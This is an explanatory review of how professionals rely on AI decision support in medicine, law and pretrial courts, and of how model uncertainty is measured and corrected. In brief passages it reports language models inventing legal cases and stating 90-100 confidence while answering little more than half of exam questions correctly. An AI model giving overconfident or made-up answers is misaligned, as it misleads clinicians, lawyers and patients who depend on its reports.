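# Trust calibration and model uncertainty in AI decision support for clinicians, lawyers and judges

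## Trust, reliance and the two ways of going wrong

AI decision support is software that gives a professional a finding, a score or an answer about a case and leaves the decision to them. Radiologists use it to read scans, ward staff get warnings about patients who may be deteriorating, lawyers ask chatbots legal questions, and judges in some US courts see a risk score before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. All of these systems make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually looks much like a right one.

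Trust calibration means matching a user's trust to the system's reliability, ideally case by case. Designers have tried to help by showing users how uncertain the system is, for instance with a percentage beside the diagnosis or a short list of possible answers. The percentage must itself be accurate. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But even a perfectly accurate percentage has no effect unless someone acts on it, so it makes sense to begin with the person and what it means to use advice well.

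### Four kinds of advice

An image classifier assigns a scan or photograph a category or a grade. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a Swedish breast screening trial in which a commercial AI system gave the mammograms of about 53,000 women a cancer-risk grade from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram graded 10, and one read each of the others. The AI also helped the radiologists spot tumours. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% when two radiologists read every mammogram without it, and that false alarms were no more common.

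Clinical risk scores are calculated from the patient's record. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software, sells a model that scores every adult in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and updates the score every 15 minutes. Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the current version by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. With the alarm threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged hospital stays involved sepsis.

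A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. CORA, the system Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. A lawyer who asks a chatbot whether a claim is out of time also gets a fluent paragraph that cites authorities.

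For courts, the example is a pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses nine factors to estimate how likely a defendant released before trial is to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime, according to *How the PSA Works* by APPR, a US project on pretrial policy. *PSA Scoring App* describes the software, which produces scores of 1 to 6 for a missed court date and a new arrest, and may add a flag for violence. This actuarial scoring is older and simpler than the machine learning behind the other examples. The judge is still in much the same position as the users of those tools, because the score "does not replace judicial discretion" (APPR, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2020).

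A single outcome cannot show whether a risk score was right or wrong. If a defendant with a low score misses a court date, the score may still have been sound, because a low risk still leaves some chance of that happening. The advice becomes right or wrong in a particular case only when someone sets a threshold that turns the score into a recommendation, such as "treat" or "release". A study's count of wrong advice from risk scores therefore depends on where that threshold lies.

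### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The terms for relying too much or too little on such systems come from research on autopilots and industrial control. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See (2004) gave examples of both in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

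For advice about single cases, the equivalents are over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough.

Relying on a system too much or too little is different from trusting it too much or too little. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, whereas reliance is a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. A doctor may think poorly of a system but follow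 it when she has no better information. Researchers have to ask people about their trust, but they can observe reliance in people's decisions.

Epic's sepsis score shows how under-reliance could arise without anyone being careless. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospital stays that Wong and colleagues examined. When a condition is that rare, even a fairly good model will raise mostly false alarms, and a nurse who has seen six in a row has some reason to discount the seventh. The conditions for disuse are therefore present, but it is a guess that staff discount the alerts, because Wong and colleagues examined the model's accuracy, not how staff responded to it.

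### Counting reliance case by case

To tell whether a person relied on advice, a researcher needs to know what that person would have decided without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have each participant decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. In the simplest setting, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations.

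Schemmer and colleagues discard four of the eight, namely those in which the first decision and the advice agree. If a doctor thinks a mole is benign, the AI classes it as benign and the doctor writes "benign", nobody can say whether she relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for the same reason. What remains are the disagreements, and two ratios summarise them:

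- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the user was first wrong, the AI was right and the user switched to the AI's answer, divided by all cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the user was first right, the AI was wrong and the user kept the right answer, divided by all cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong.

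RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Low RAIR means under-reliance and low RSR means over-reliance. The ratios are separate because a person can score high on one and low on the other. For example, someone who always defers to the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

An invented example shows what the ratios add. Suppose a professional and an AI each judge the same 100 cases, with two possible answers to each. Both are right in 60 cases. Only the AI is right in 20, only the professional in 10, and neither in the last 10. Alone, then, the professional gets 70% right and the AI gets 80%. Now the professional sees the advice and may revise. Say that RAIR and RSR are both 60%, and that where the two agreed nothing changes. Of the 20 cases in which only the AI was right the professional switches in 12, and of the 10 in which only the professional was right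 she holds firm in 6. Her final accuracy is

60 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.6 × 10) = 60 + 12 + 6 = 78%.

Her 78% with the AI's help was better than the 70% she managed unaided, but lower than the AI's score by itself. A hospital that compared only her two scores would be pleased, and would miss the four patients the AI made worse off because she had the right answer and gave it up on bad advice.

Nor does the figure of 78% pin down how she behaved. Four quite different professionals would arrive at it:

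| RAIR | RSR | Right advice taken (of 20) | Right answers kept (of 10) | Right answers abandoned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 12 | 6 | 4 | 78% |
| 80% | 20% | 16 | 2 | 8 | 78% |
| 90% | 0% | 18 | 0 | 10 | 78% |
| 40% | 100% | 8 | 10 | 0 | 78% |

The professional with a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 20% switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements when the AI is right and in 80% when it is wrong, so she cannot tell good advice from bad. Her average is still as high as that of the professional who has some ability to do so.

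Counting how often professionals change their minds is not enough either, because the same number of changes can improve or reduce accuracy. At 60% on both ratios, the professional switches 16 times, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse. Another could also switch 16 times, but 6 for the better and 10 for the worse, and end at 66% accuracy, below where she started.

The choice of denominator also matters when comparing studies that report how often people "followed wrong advice". The AI in the example is wrong in 20 cases. The professional made the same error from the start and stuck to it in 10 of these, and adopted it after seeing the advice in 4 more. Her final answer therefore matches wrong advice in 14 cases of 20, or 70%. Schemmer and colleagues count only the 10 cases in which she did not start with the error, which puts over-reliance at 4 in 10, or 40%. Both figures are correct, but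 only the second isolates the harm that the advice did.

### What would count as appropriate

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. At 78%, the professional fails that test because she rejected right advice 8 times and kept her own right answer against wrong advice only 6 times. The standard is strict, and one can reasonably object to it as a rule for practice, since a doctor or judge is responsible for the decision in a way that software is not. Schemmer and colleagues also note that appropriateness has an ethical side. Still, anyone who applies the test has to ask the awkward question of what the human adds.

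The answer depends on whether the AI's errors have a pattern that a person can detect. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, the best policy on performance grounds is always to follow whichever is better on average, the person or the AI. In the example, that means following the AI and scoring 80%. A professional might know that the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, so that her overall level of trust is correct, and still be unable to improve on that policy. She lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

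*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related comparison between what people achieve and the best result possible from combining the human's and the AI's predictions. In the example, choosing between the two answers with hindsight would give 90% accuracy, because both were wrong in 10 cases, but a person who sees only the two answers cannot do better than 80%. Closing that gap requires information about the individual case, from the professional's own knowledge or the system's display, which a general notice that the AI is 80% accurate does not provide.

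### What trust ratings and averages miss

An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates how a trust questionnaire may miss a change in reliance. About 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly half of the reviews chosen. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw the words in the review that had led to it. RAIR was 30% in the first group and 39% in the second, a borderline statistically significant difference, while RSR stayed at about 70%. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

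Efforts to make people more sceptical can also seem more successful than they are. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 lay people answer reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and guess the number of beans in a jar, with advice from the language model GPT-4o. They tried three interventions, including a warning to check the answer. The interventions reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including correct advice. Measured by over-reliance alone, they would have looked successful. In some conditions, participants' confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than after a right one, which is a reason to doubt self-reports in general.

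Research practice is improving slowly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because each measured over-reliance, under-reliance or something similar. Even so, only 10 used RAIR, and 20 tested lay people or online crowd workers. Among professionals, Chanda and colleagues found a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6% in 46 physicians, close to the values in the invented example. There is much less evidence on lawyers and judges.

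### When the right answer comes to light

All of these measures depend on someone eventually learning the right answer, which in medicine can take years. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear from the AI may not learn of the mistake for that long, and by then will have read thousands of other mammograms.

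Lawyers are better placed to catch cases that an LLM has invented, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes that a case does not exist. Checking whether a real case supports the point takes longer, because somebody has to read it, and it may not be clear whether the advice as a whole was sound until a court rules.

A judge who orders detention never learns whether the decision was right, because all three outcomes that the PSA predicts are things people do on release, such as missing a court date or being arrested. When a judge releases someone despite a high score and that person is arrested again, the error is visible and sometimes public. But if she detains someone whose score pointed to release, she may have caught something the tool missed, or she may have jailed someone who would have returned to court without any trouble. Researchers cannot know either,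 so they must guess what the defendant would have done before they can include the case in a table of RAIR and RSR.

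## How often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice

Researchers who study doctors can avoid the problem of not knowing the right answer by choosing scans or written cases with a known diagnosis. They add wrong advice to some of them and count how often clinicians follow it. Such experiments are good for detecting over-reliance but worse for detecting when doctors reject correct advice, so the evidence on that mistake is harder to piece together.

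### Wrong advice on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI but was actually controlled by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

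According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct mammogram category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly less than 20% of the time and very experienced ones less than half the time. The very experienced group had only five members, while the other groups had 11 each.

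The gap of 60 percentage points for the inexperienced readers reflects both the help that good advice gave and the harm that bad advice did. The size of each effect is unknown because the researchers never had anyone read the mammograms without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, noted in its coverage. If the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right on their own, for example, then good advice added 20 points and bad advice took away 40. The bad advice must have done real harm, because it is hard to believe that trained radiologists would score only 20% unaided.

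*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing baseline, readers' performance without AI, though for a different task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once without AI and once with it. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels as an aneurysm. The table compares the two experiments.

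| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans with a false AI finding called unremarkable, reading alone | The same scans, reading with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

For the brain scans, the 40-point drop among inexperienced readers is relative to their own unaided readings of the same images. The very experienced readers' results did not change. However, each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings, and the mammography result is a reason not to conclude that experts are immune.

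In both experiments the AI gave wrong advice, but an AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that readers looked less often and for less time at the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a reason to look elsewhere. This error is harder to guard against than a false mark, because the reader has no mark to check.

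Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what people call automation bias may be the way clinicians take advice from any source when they are unsure.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A radiologist can check a suspicious spot against the image, but a wrong diagnosis from an LLM comes as a fluent argument. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians trained in AI would catch such errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases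 and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The physicians who got sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second group's.

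These averages appear to cover all six cases, which dilutes the effect. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The effect on those who consulted it was probably larger still.

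As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that AI training is useless. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians.) *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

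### Pulled halfway

Many clinical judgements are quantities, so a clinician can move part of the way towards an AI's estimate instead of simply following or rejecting it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

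To see how far the AI pulled each expert, the researchers compared how far the second estimate lay from the first and from the AI's figure:

reliance = |second − first| / (|second − AI| + |second − first|)

The result is 0 for an expert who ignores the AI and 1 for an expert who adopts its figure. The average was 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway toward the AI's figure.

Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is sensible if the adviser is about as good as the expert and makes different mistakes, and the experts' estimates did get closer to the truth on average. But the experts also moved towards the AI's advice when it was poor, though less strongly. An expert who first says 20% and sees a bad estimate of 40% ends up at about 30%. One common DNA test needs at least 25% of the cells to be tumour cells to work reliably. If the true figure was below 25%, the expert has now approved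 a sample that may produce a false negative, despite never fully accepting the AI's estimate.

The researchers also counted how often experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. This happened in 67 of the 560 assessments with AI. In 29 of them the AI was right and the expert corrected an error, and in 38 the AI was wrong and the expert abandoned a correct judgement, so these switches introduced more errors than they fixed, even though average accuracy improved. The difference between 29 and 38 is weak evidence about the AI's effect, because no one repeated the task without AI and ordinary inconsistency over two weeks could account for some of the switches in both directions.

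Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments. RSR counts only those in which the expert was first right and the AI wrong, and the rate of over-reliance among those would be higher. The 7% and the 60-point gap in mammography are also different fractions, so comparing them does not show that pathologists are far more sceptical than radiologists.

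### Right advice refused

The clearest figures on both rejecting right advice and following wrong advice come from the 46 physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested. The physicians kept their own wrong answer in about 36% of the cases where only the AI was right, and gave up their correct answer in about 35% of the cases where only they were right. The lay people who judged hotel reviews rejected correct advice more often, refusing most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

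Rosbach and colleagues likewise describe their pathologists as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. This is consistent with the average pull of 0.51, because an expert can move halfway toward the AI's estimate without crossing the cutoff for the patient's test. For example, an expert who says 5% and sees 35% may move to 20%, which can still be on the same side of the cutoff. If the AI was right, she has rejected correct advice about the test, even though she changed her estimate.

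Clinicians may miss out on more good advice in open-ended diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Half the physicians had access to GPT-4, and half had only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so a physician who submitted its answers unchanged would probably have outscored most of the others.

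The 16-point gap between 76% and 92% may reflect widespread under-reliance, but it cannot serve as a measured rate of rejected advice. The physicians had to write their own questions to the model, and anyone who asked a vague question and got a vague answer had no good advice to reject. Goh and colleagues suggest poor prompting as one explanation, along with physicians fixing on their first idea and dismissing correct suggestions that conflicted with it. As Sánchez notes, they did not test any of these explanations.

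A clinician's override rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right alerts, even though it seems a more direct measure and hospital computers can record every override. Most alerts may deserve to be overridden. Sánchez reviews an independent test of an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, in which only 12% of alerts were correct. Two hypothetical nurses who each receive 100 such alerts could both override 90. The first overrides all 88 false alarms and 2 real alerts, and acts on 10 patients who have sepsis. The second overrides all 12 real alerts and 78 false alarms, and acts on 10 patients who don't have sepsis. Their override rates are identical, although the first nurse is using a poor tool about as well as anyone could and the second would do better picking alerts at random.

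A low override rate is also hard to interpret. Clinicians may be accepting everything, the model may be accurate, or the software may make disagreement awkward. Sánchez therefore recommends studying override rates only alongside clinical audit.

Clinicians may reject advice because they fear blame, but malpractice law does not consistently favor rejecting it. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for disregarding a right one.

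### What changes the rates

In each of the three image-reading experiments that compared levels of experience, the most experienced people were the least swayed by advice. Rosbach and colleagues grouped their experts into four bands, from under 5 to over 15 years in the field, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The total difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands is large relative to the average reliance of 0.51, although only two participants were in the lowest band.

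Experts who are less swayed by advice aren't necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. The pathology measure falls just as much when an expert ignores a correct estimate as when she ignores a wrong one, and the researchers warn that experience may lead people to underuse accurate advice. The mammography results are more encouraging, because very experienced radiologists did as well as everyone else when the advice was right and much better when it was wrong. They may have spotted the errors, or they may have known the answers and paid less attention to the advice.

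Pathologists who were more confident in their estimate before seeing the AI's figure relied on it slightly less, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident in their final estimate had relied on the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that feeling reassured by the AI makes people rely on it. It is equally plausible that relying on the AI makes people more confident, because adopting its figure makes the two opinions agree, and agreement is reassuring. Under either explanation, a clinician's confidence after seeing the advice is a poor guide to whether she has checked it.

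The evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on AI advice is mixed. The pathologists judged half the images against a 10-second countdown, and their average reliance rose from 0.48 without it to 0.54 with it. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 19 of 280 cases under both conditions, but in those cases their final estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, this difference is weak evidence at best. Outside medicine, some experiments have found that people rely on automation more under time pressure, and others that they rely on it less. A countdown for each image also differs from the pressure pathologists actually face, which is to finish a tray of slides by the evening.

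Liu and colleagues report that users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. A doctor can recheck a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but Sánchez observes that checking a proposed diagnosis for a patient with six symptoms takes much the same reasoning as making one. He suggests this as one reason why AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps in trials but did not help them in the GPT-4 experiment. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, it applies to both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a doctor who cannot check the advice has no good way to decide whether to follow it.

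### From the laboratory to the clinic

These percentages don't measure how often clinicians make such mistakes at work, because experimenters deliberately include many wrong suggestions so that they have enough to analyze. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the main set's suggestions were wrong. At that rate, inexperienced readers with the accuracies in the table would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly. If only 2% of the suggestions were wrong and readers reacted the same way to each one, they would rate over 78% correctly, only slightly less than with perfect advice.

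Clinicians may not react the same way when the AI's errors are rarer. If an AI is wrong three times in ten, an alert reader has many chances to notice. An AI that is wrong once in fifty may make no errors for a whole morning, and a reader has less reason to check the next suggestion after finding 49 correct. Rarer errors mean less total harm, but each may be more likely to be missed. None of the experiments here varied the share of wrong advice, so they can't settle whether this happens.

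The cases are unusual too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to study how such a high proportion affects radiologists. In the Swedish screening trial described earlier, radiologists found cancer in 5 or 6 women per 1,000. A radiologist who knows that a test set contains many cancers searches it differently. Her mistakes in the test also don't affect any patients, which could make her more careless than at work, or more willing to trust her own judgement.

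That trial is the best available check on the laboratory results. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Such a gain would be hard to explain if the AI had been wrong as often as the sham system in the mammography experiment and radiologists had followed it as readily. However, the trial measured the net effect of a whole programme, in which the AI also decided which mammograms got a second reader. The results show that the AI did more good than harm in that programme, but not how often radiologists accepted a wrong all-clear. A hospital with a worse AI could see less benefit and more harm, even with equally conscientious staff.

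Short experiments also cannot show how months of working with AI affect the clinicians who are supposed to catch its errors. Sánchez found one study with direct evidence, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Nineteen experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after. The study only compared the two periods, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season could explain the drop.

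## Where a model's uncertainty figure comes from and when it misleads

With a percentage showing how likely each answer is to be right, a busy clinician or lawyer would know which advice to check first. Almost any AI system can produce one, but one system may calculate it from thousands of past cases with known outcomes while another asks a chatbot to rate itself, and the two percentages look the same on the screen.

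### Two reasons for a figure of 60%

Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of pneumonia. Perhaps 60% of patients with exactly these findings have pneumonia and the rest don't. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data of the same kind won't remove it. Or the training data may have contained hardly any patients like this one, which makes the 60% little better than a guess. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is a reason for the doctor to order another test, while epistemic uncertainty is a reason to give the model less weight.

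The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information the model receives. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 71-year-old man whom a screening model wrongly classed as having lung cancer. The paper's method traced about half of the model's uncertainty to the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this replied that it was necessary to know how much he smokes. Asking him could have helped, even though thousands more records with the same yes-or-no entry might not have.

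Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of uncertainty makes a case hard to predict. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used 102,721 US civil cases to forecast, at each new filing, whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. A basic model that used facts such as the court, the area of law and the type of party was right 58% of the time. Adding the text of the filings, the results of similar cases and the records of judges and law firms raised this to 61%, but did not help in the least predictable cases. The law may have left those outcomes open, or the parties may have known things that were not on file. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

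### Checking the figure against results

A single outcome cannot show whether a stated confidence or a risk score was accurate, so checking a model's calibration takes many answers. The table covers 100 diagnoses by an invented model.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 43 | 86% | 9 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

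The model is overconfident at the top of its range and accurate at the bottom. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It sorts n answers into groups B₁ to B_M by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and weights each gap by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here that is (0.5 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.075, an average gap of 7.5 percentage points.

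The Brier score works on single answers instead of groups. It takes the stated probability p of each answer, subtracts the result y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squares:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while one at 60% adds 0.36, so confident mistakes raise the score most. The invented model's score is 0.178.

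Replacing all of the model's figures with its overall accuracy, 76%, makes calibration perfect and reduces ECE to zero, because answers marked 76% are right 76% of the time. But when every diagnosis is marked 76%, a doctor can't tell from the figures which ones to check. The Brier score reflects some of this loss, rising slightly to 0.182.

A third measure, AUROC, directly captures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. The original figures have an AUROC of 0.65 despite being overconfident, while the perfectly calibrated 76% has an AUROC of 0.5.

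*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to improve the confidence that models state when they answer questions about medical images. On one test set, an existing method called SteerConf had an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693. The researchers' own method had a much worse ECE, 0.184, but a much better AUROC, 0.926. They explain that SteerConf and similar methods produce confidence figures clustered near the average accuracy, which keeps ECE low but leaves users unable to pick out the errors. A buyer who compared the two methods on ECE alone would choose the one that is worse for deciding which answers to check.

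A vendor's claim that a model is "well calibrated" can also cause confusion, because the term has two meanings. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and notes that other papers use it for the match between stated and observed rates.

### Classifier probabilities and how developers correct them

An image classifier computes a raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Scores of 3 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia", for example, become 95% and 5%. Training adjusts the classifier to bring the percentage for the right category as close to 100 as possible. It can keep raising that percentage on the training images after accuracy on new images has stopped improving, which makes the output too confident.

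Temperature scaling is a simple correction. Developers divide every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

probability of category i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

With T = 2, the scores of 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the 95% drops to 82%. Developers choose the T that best fits cases they kept out of training. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), for example, sets aside 20% of the data for this. The correction can make an overconfident classifier's percentages accurate. When there are only two categories, however, it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so the percentages become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

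Another approach, called a deep ensemble, is to train several models on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five models all give one patient a 60% chance of pneumonia, and give a second patient 98%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 12%. Both averages are 60%. The agreement suggests that the first patient's findings are ambiguous, while the wide spread for the second suggests that the training data was not enough to settle how to read such a case. An ensemble can therefore help separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which a single percentage cannot. However, models trained on the same data may share its gaps, so all five can agree on a wrong answer.

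### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the user a prediction set, which is a list of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the rate is 90%, so the permitted share of misses, α, is 0.1. Developers need past cases with known answers, say 99, that they did not use to train the model.

1. For each past case, they take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model gave the truth little chance.
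2. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. (In general this is position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.) Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%. If the model gives 55% to pneumonia, 25% to heart failure, 12% to a blood clot in the lung and 8% to everything else, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

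The method guarantees that

P(true answer in set) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the result for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This is true even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model produces longer lists than a good one.

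The 90% is an average over all patients. Of 1,000 patients, say 100 have an unusual form of the disease. If the lists contain the right answer for 855 of the 900 ordinary patients and 45 of the other 100, the total is 900 and the guarantee holds exactly, but the lists omit the right answer for more than half of the patients with the unusual form. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group, but they have to name the groups in advance and have enough past cases from each.

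The 90% also doesn't apply to any particular list. Lists with one diagnosis might contain the correct one 97% of the time and lists with four only 75%, as long as the rate across all lists is 90%. A doctor who assumes that a list with one diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right is relying on something the method doesn't guarantee.

### Getting a figure out of a language model

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, that letter's probability can serve as a confidence score. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared this score with the confidence models state when asked (verbalised confidence). They gave nine LLMs 2,522 questions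 from the US medical licensing exam and had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The typical rating was between 90 and 100 for every model, including one that got only 56.5% of the questions right.

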